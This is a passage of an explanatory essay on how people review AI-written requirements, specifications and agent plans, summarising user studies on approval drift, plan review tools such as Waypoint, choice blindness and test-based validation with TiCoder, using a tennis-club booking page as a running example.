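GPT-4's documents scored 1.12 points higher on average (p = 0.002), while ratings of completeness did not differ significantly. But both GPT-4 and the freelancers had to guess what was wanted. The freelancers could not interview anyone, although interviews did best in the experiments on elicitation, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with an analyst who can ask questions. GPT-4's document was always number 01 and the freelancer's number 02, so reading order may have affected the scores. Two employees of Crowdbotics, a company that sells software for this kind of work, wrote the study.

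A single score for a whole document can hide a lot of drift. GPT-4's lists averaged about 38 features. Someone who rated a list 9 out of 10 may have wanted every feature, or may have overlooked several they would have rejected if asked about each one.

People also gave higher scores to documents they thought a human had written. These averaged 8.52, compared with 7.38 for documents they attributed to AI, regardless of who had actually written them. A good match may have convinced people that the author was human, or people may have been more generous to work they believed was human. If they were more generous, the scores partly measure something other than the match.

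In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software engineering students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new program in which developers write code. GPT-4o revised the requirements using what the participants had reported about their background. The participants then judged the revisions one at a time, comparing each with their original.

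Participants typically rated the revisions as clearer and closer to their intent. Of the qualities they rated, match to intent improved the least, and they chose "worse" for it most often. In 43% of the 130 comparisons, they found that the revision had added something they considered important but had not stated. They judged seven revisions (5%) to contain factual or logical errors. Nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus, although 20 of the 26 participants reported that no important detail was missing.

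Ten participants had a lot of experience with such programs, and they found six of the seven errors, a rate of 12% over their 50 revisions. The other 16 found one error in 80 revisions. If GPT-4o made errors equally often for both groups, the less experienced participants missed about nine. The groups had written different requirements, so the true error rates may have differed, but Mircea and colleagues also suspect that experienced users were better at noticing errors.

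The 43% is harder to interpret. A participant may already have had the wish that the revision expressed, or may have formed it while reading the revision. The second case isn't necessarily drift, since people form some wishes only when they have something to react to. The survey question doesn't distinguish the two cases, and participants might not have been able to either.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may well get higher ratings. Higher ratings still wouldn't show how often people approve something they don't want.

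### What approval is worth

Suppose one line in ten of a specification is wrong. The secretary approves 95% of the correct lines but also 60% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved line is wrong:

P(wrong | approved) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

The review lowered the error rate only from 10% to 6.6%. If the secretary caught nine in ten of the wrong lines, the rate would fall to 1.2%. If the secretary approved wrong lines as readily as correct ones, the rate would stay at 10%, however many lines they rejected.

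He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) report something close to this last case in *Plan-Then-Execute*. In their experiment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment and a flight booking. The agent's plans were flawed for three tasks and sound for the other three. The reported averages imply that people who could not edit the plans trusted both the flawed and the sound ones about 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate which plans were good.

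In the study by He et al., letting people edit the plans did not make them better at judging the plans. Editing slightly improved one flawed plan, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered the three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The flawed plan had a step that combined two actions, which led the agent to miss a transaction, and few people would think to look for that. The researchers had also assigned the tasks, so nobody was checking a plan for something they wanted themselves. The secretary would probably do better with L2.

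Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors on purpose. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, errors included. Before writing their feedback, participants did one of four things:

- picked a step and identified an assumption behind it;
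- picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed;
- did both;
- clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". Participants rated doing both exercises most helpful, but doing both did not significantly reduce the number of faulty plans they accepted.

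An appendix seems to contradict the main result. After adjusting for individual differences, it reports accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group with no exercise and 58% for the "what if" group. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the same ranking as the main text, so the most likely explanation is that the statistical model counted mistakes as successes. Because this is unconfirmed, the experiment is modest evidence for asking about assumptions.

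The method still suits the problem. In a separate set of interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the participant had to name an assumption for the exercise, they noticed that the plan relied on information the task had never supplied. A secretary who had to name an assumption behind L2 might say that every match lasts an hour, and immediately realize that this is false.

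### How carefully people review plans

Participants in those experiments had the job of reviewing the plan, whereas people at work have other things to do. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents present for approval. Six described skimming the plans, limiting their reading time or going straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. After repeated confirmations, one of them had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

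Approving a specification without reading it closely can be sensible if mistakes are easy to reverse, but the record of approval may then not show that anyone checked it. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment in which engineers approved 82% of the plans an agent produced. That rate could reflect good plans or careless reviewing.

The researchers then built a review tool, Waypoint, that shows the agent's assumptions and decisions as separate items, which a developer can reject or comment on. It also lists what the agent couldn't inspect. Sixteen developers used it for one task and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for another.

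With Waypoint, developers made 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour, compared with 7 in the ordinary mode. They also made 20 requests for tests and evidence, compared with 6. Review and revision took 18 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8 in the ordinary mode. But in seven of the 32 sessions, some with each tool, the developer approved the plan without asking for any change or explanation.

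Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a plan after using Waypoint, but they did not score significantly higher on a comprehension quiz. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed an improvement in how well they understood the plan. Still, the evidence is stronger for greater confidence than for greater understanding. Confidence is a poor substitute for understanding because it can be misplaced, as it was when participants in Onagh and Nayebi's study overestimated how many tests their programs would pass.

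The finished program also has to reflect the correction. Felder and colleagues had agents build programs from all the accepted plans and traced 51 of the developers' requests. The agents failed to follow 7 of the 18 requests from the ordinary mode and 2 of the 33 from Waypoint.

The most harmful problems may be among the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways agents depart from what people expect. The failures users rated as more severe were also those they thought harder to notice. These ratings are impressions, since the researchers did not measure how often users noticed each failure.

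### Taking the model's version as one's own

Careful reading doesn't help if the reader comes to prefer the model's version. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with political opinions. In the main experiment, 1,501 people in the UK each wrote a paragraph on three proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph on the person's behalf, using a numerical rating of their agreement, their notes or their full paragraph.

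The researchers asked people to edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinion, but people changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, one reason they gave was that it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones came from AI. In the AI versions, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, warnings about such effects did not change how often people edited the text or which version they preferred.

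The less the person supplied, the more the impression changed. Across 20 measures, the average shift was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or notes, and 5 to 6 points when it had the full paragraph. This is consistent with the model filling the gaps with its own defaults.

Röttger and colleagues used the writer's own paragraph as the standard of comparison, but that paragraph may have expressed the writer's opinion badly. Some of what they call distortion could therefore be an improvement, as many of the writers believed. Specifications raise the same difficulty. The battalion commanders who accepted decisions unlike their own may have heard a better idea or just found the reasoning persuasive.

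People will even defend a choice they did not make, an effect that psychologists call *choice blindness*. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, summarises the classic experiment, in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped them. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise, they gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. When researchers reversed people's answers on moral questions, participants noticed 33% to 50% of the changes, but some still argued for the reversed position. In another experiment, secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

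Wu repeated the procedure with text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Wu then showed each person, four times, an answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in for it stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

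These participants had no personal stake in the answers, and the page did not show both versions side by side. The tennis secretary knows the club and should notice more. But if the specification arrives a week after the instruction, under the heading "Your requirements", and a developer asks why an administrator has to approve bookings, the secretary might reply that it stops two members from taking the same hour. That is a plausible argument for L3 but very weak evidence that the club wanted it. A safer check would be to ask the secretary, before showing them L3, what should happen when a member finds a free hour.

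### Judging examples instead of rules

A rule covers many cases at once, which is what makes it hard to judge. *Test-based validation* has the person judge single cases instead. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, TiCoder, and evaluates it with Python developers and on two sets of programming problems. It works like this:

1. A language model writes several programs and several tests from the user's request.
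2. TiCoder runs the programs and looks for tests on which their outputs differ.
3. The user sees such a test with a proposed result, and answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. TiCoder uses the answers to discard or rank the programs.

Lahiri gives the example of finding the elements that two lists share. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], TiCoder proposes the result [2, 3], and the user accepts it. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it proposes [2, 2]. The user rejects this, so TiCoder drops the programs that keep duplicates. ClarifyGPT also looks for inputs on which programs differ, but it then asks the user a question in words. TiCoder shows the user a result, so they don't have to imagine what a rule about duplicates would do.

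In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it (p < 0.001), and they reported less mental effort. The sample is small. The problems also had known answers, so the study shows that examples help people who understand the intent to recognise whether code meets it. Someone who has not yet decided what they want could only answer "undefined" when shown an example.

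Examples can also expose faults that experts miss when they read a specification. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for the same shared-elements task, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. A program that always returned an empty result would have met both conditions.

Researchers found the gap with an automatic check that takes an input and its correct output, changes the output, and tests whether the specification still accepts it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, replacing the correct output 2, 3 with an empty list would reveal the fault. The check needs outputs known to be correct, and each "yes" from the user supplies one.

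### A question for the tennis club

Take the ten versions of the booking page that split six to four over whether an administrator must approve a booking. Suppose that nine of them allow only one-hour bookings, and one also allows two hours. A system with time for a single question might choose the one that should eliminate the most versions. If each of n versions is equally likely to be right, and k of them give one result while the rest give the other, the expected number left after an answer is:

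(k² + (n − k)²) / n

For approval, this is (36 + 16) / 10 = 5.2 versions. For the length of a booking, it is (81 + 1) / 10 = 8.2, so the system would ask about approval.

For this club, the other question would have removed more, because the secretary's answer rules out nine of the ten versions. The formula goes wrong because it treats how often the model writes a rule as the chance that the club wants it. A rule that almost every version shares may be only a learned default. Since an example takes only seconds to judge, the system should ask about the nine-to-one split as well:

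> The court is free on Saturday afternoon. A member asks for it from 2:00 to 4:00, and the page refuses. Is this right?

The secretary answers no, so L2 has to change. Being asked about a two-hour request reminded the secretary of doubles, which the question "Do bookings last an hour?" might not have done. The secretary has identified a booking that is in W, the set of bookings the club wants, but not in P, the set the specification permits.

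One answer doesn't settle what should replace L2. The model could now allow bookings of any length or set a maximum of two hours. Asking about a booking from 2:00 to 5:00 would distinguish between these rules. In a third case, two singles players ask for two hours, and the club may never have had to decide whether to allow that. From each answer, the model learns only whether one booking belongs in W, so it still has to guess the rule that connects the answers.

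The wording of the question also matters, because a hurried reader may accept the answer suggested by "The page refuses. Is this right?" The system could instead show both outcomes and let the secretary choose, or ask what the page should do.

This procedure would not reveal the school's sessions, because all ten versions treat Tuesday like any other day. A prototype might reveal them if it displays an ordinary week with every hour open, since the secretary can see that Tuesday is wrong even if nobody suspected a problem. But the secretary might look only at Saturday. A stricter trial would be to enter last month's bookings from the club's paper diary. If the diary includes the school's sessions, the secretary will find at the first Tuesday that the page has no way to reserve the court for a non-member.

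### From a few tests to full specifications

Lahiri places such tests at one end of the range of specifications in *intent formalization*, a research agenda for automatically translating informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. Conditions that software checks while a program runs come next, followed by logical specifications that it can prove for every possible input. The far end consists of specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough for software to generate the program from it. Lahiri advises starting with a few tests where readings are likely to differ, and using stronger specifications where reliability matters more.

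More general specifications cover more cases but are harder for the person to judge. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. For example, the invariant "No two confirmed bookings overlap" is much quicker to read than a list of every possible clash. But because it is a rule, it brings back the reading problems that examples were meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to have the secretary read a few general rules and judge one or two borderline cases for each.

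Most of the evidence comes from benchmark problems, where a test consists of an input and an output. A test of a booking page may also have to include several members, a calendar and the order in which people act. Lahiri's list of open problems includes scaling up, measuring the quality of specifications and designing the interaction with people.

Specifications also have to stay valid as software changes. TiCoder's approved tests remain in use as checks on later versions of a program, which helps only while the intent behind them stays the same. If the club builds a second court, a test that requires the page to refuse two bookings for the same hour will reject a correct program, and somebody will have to ask the secretary again.
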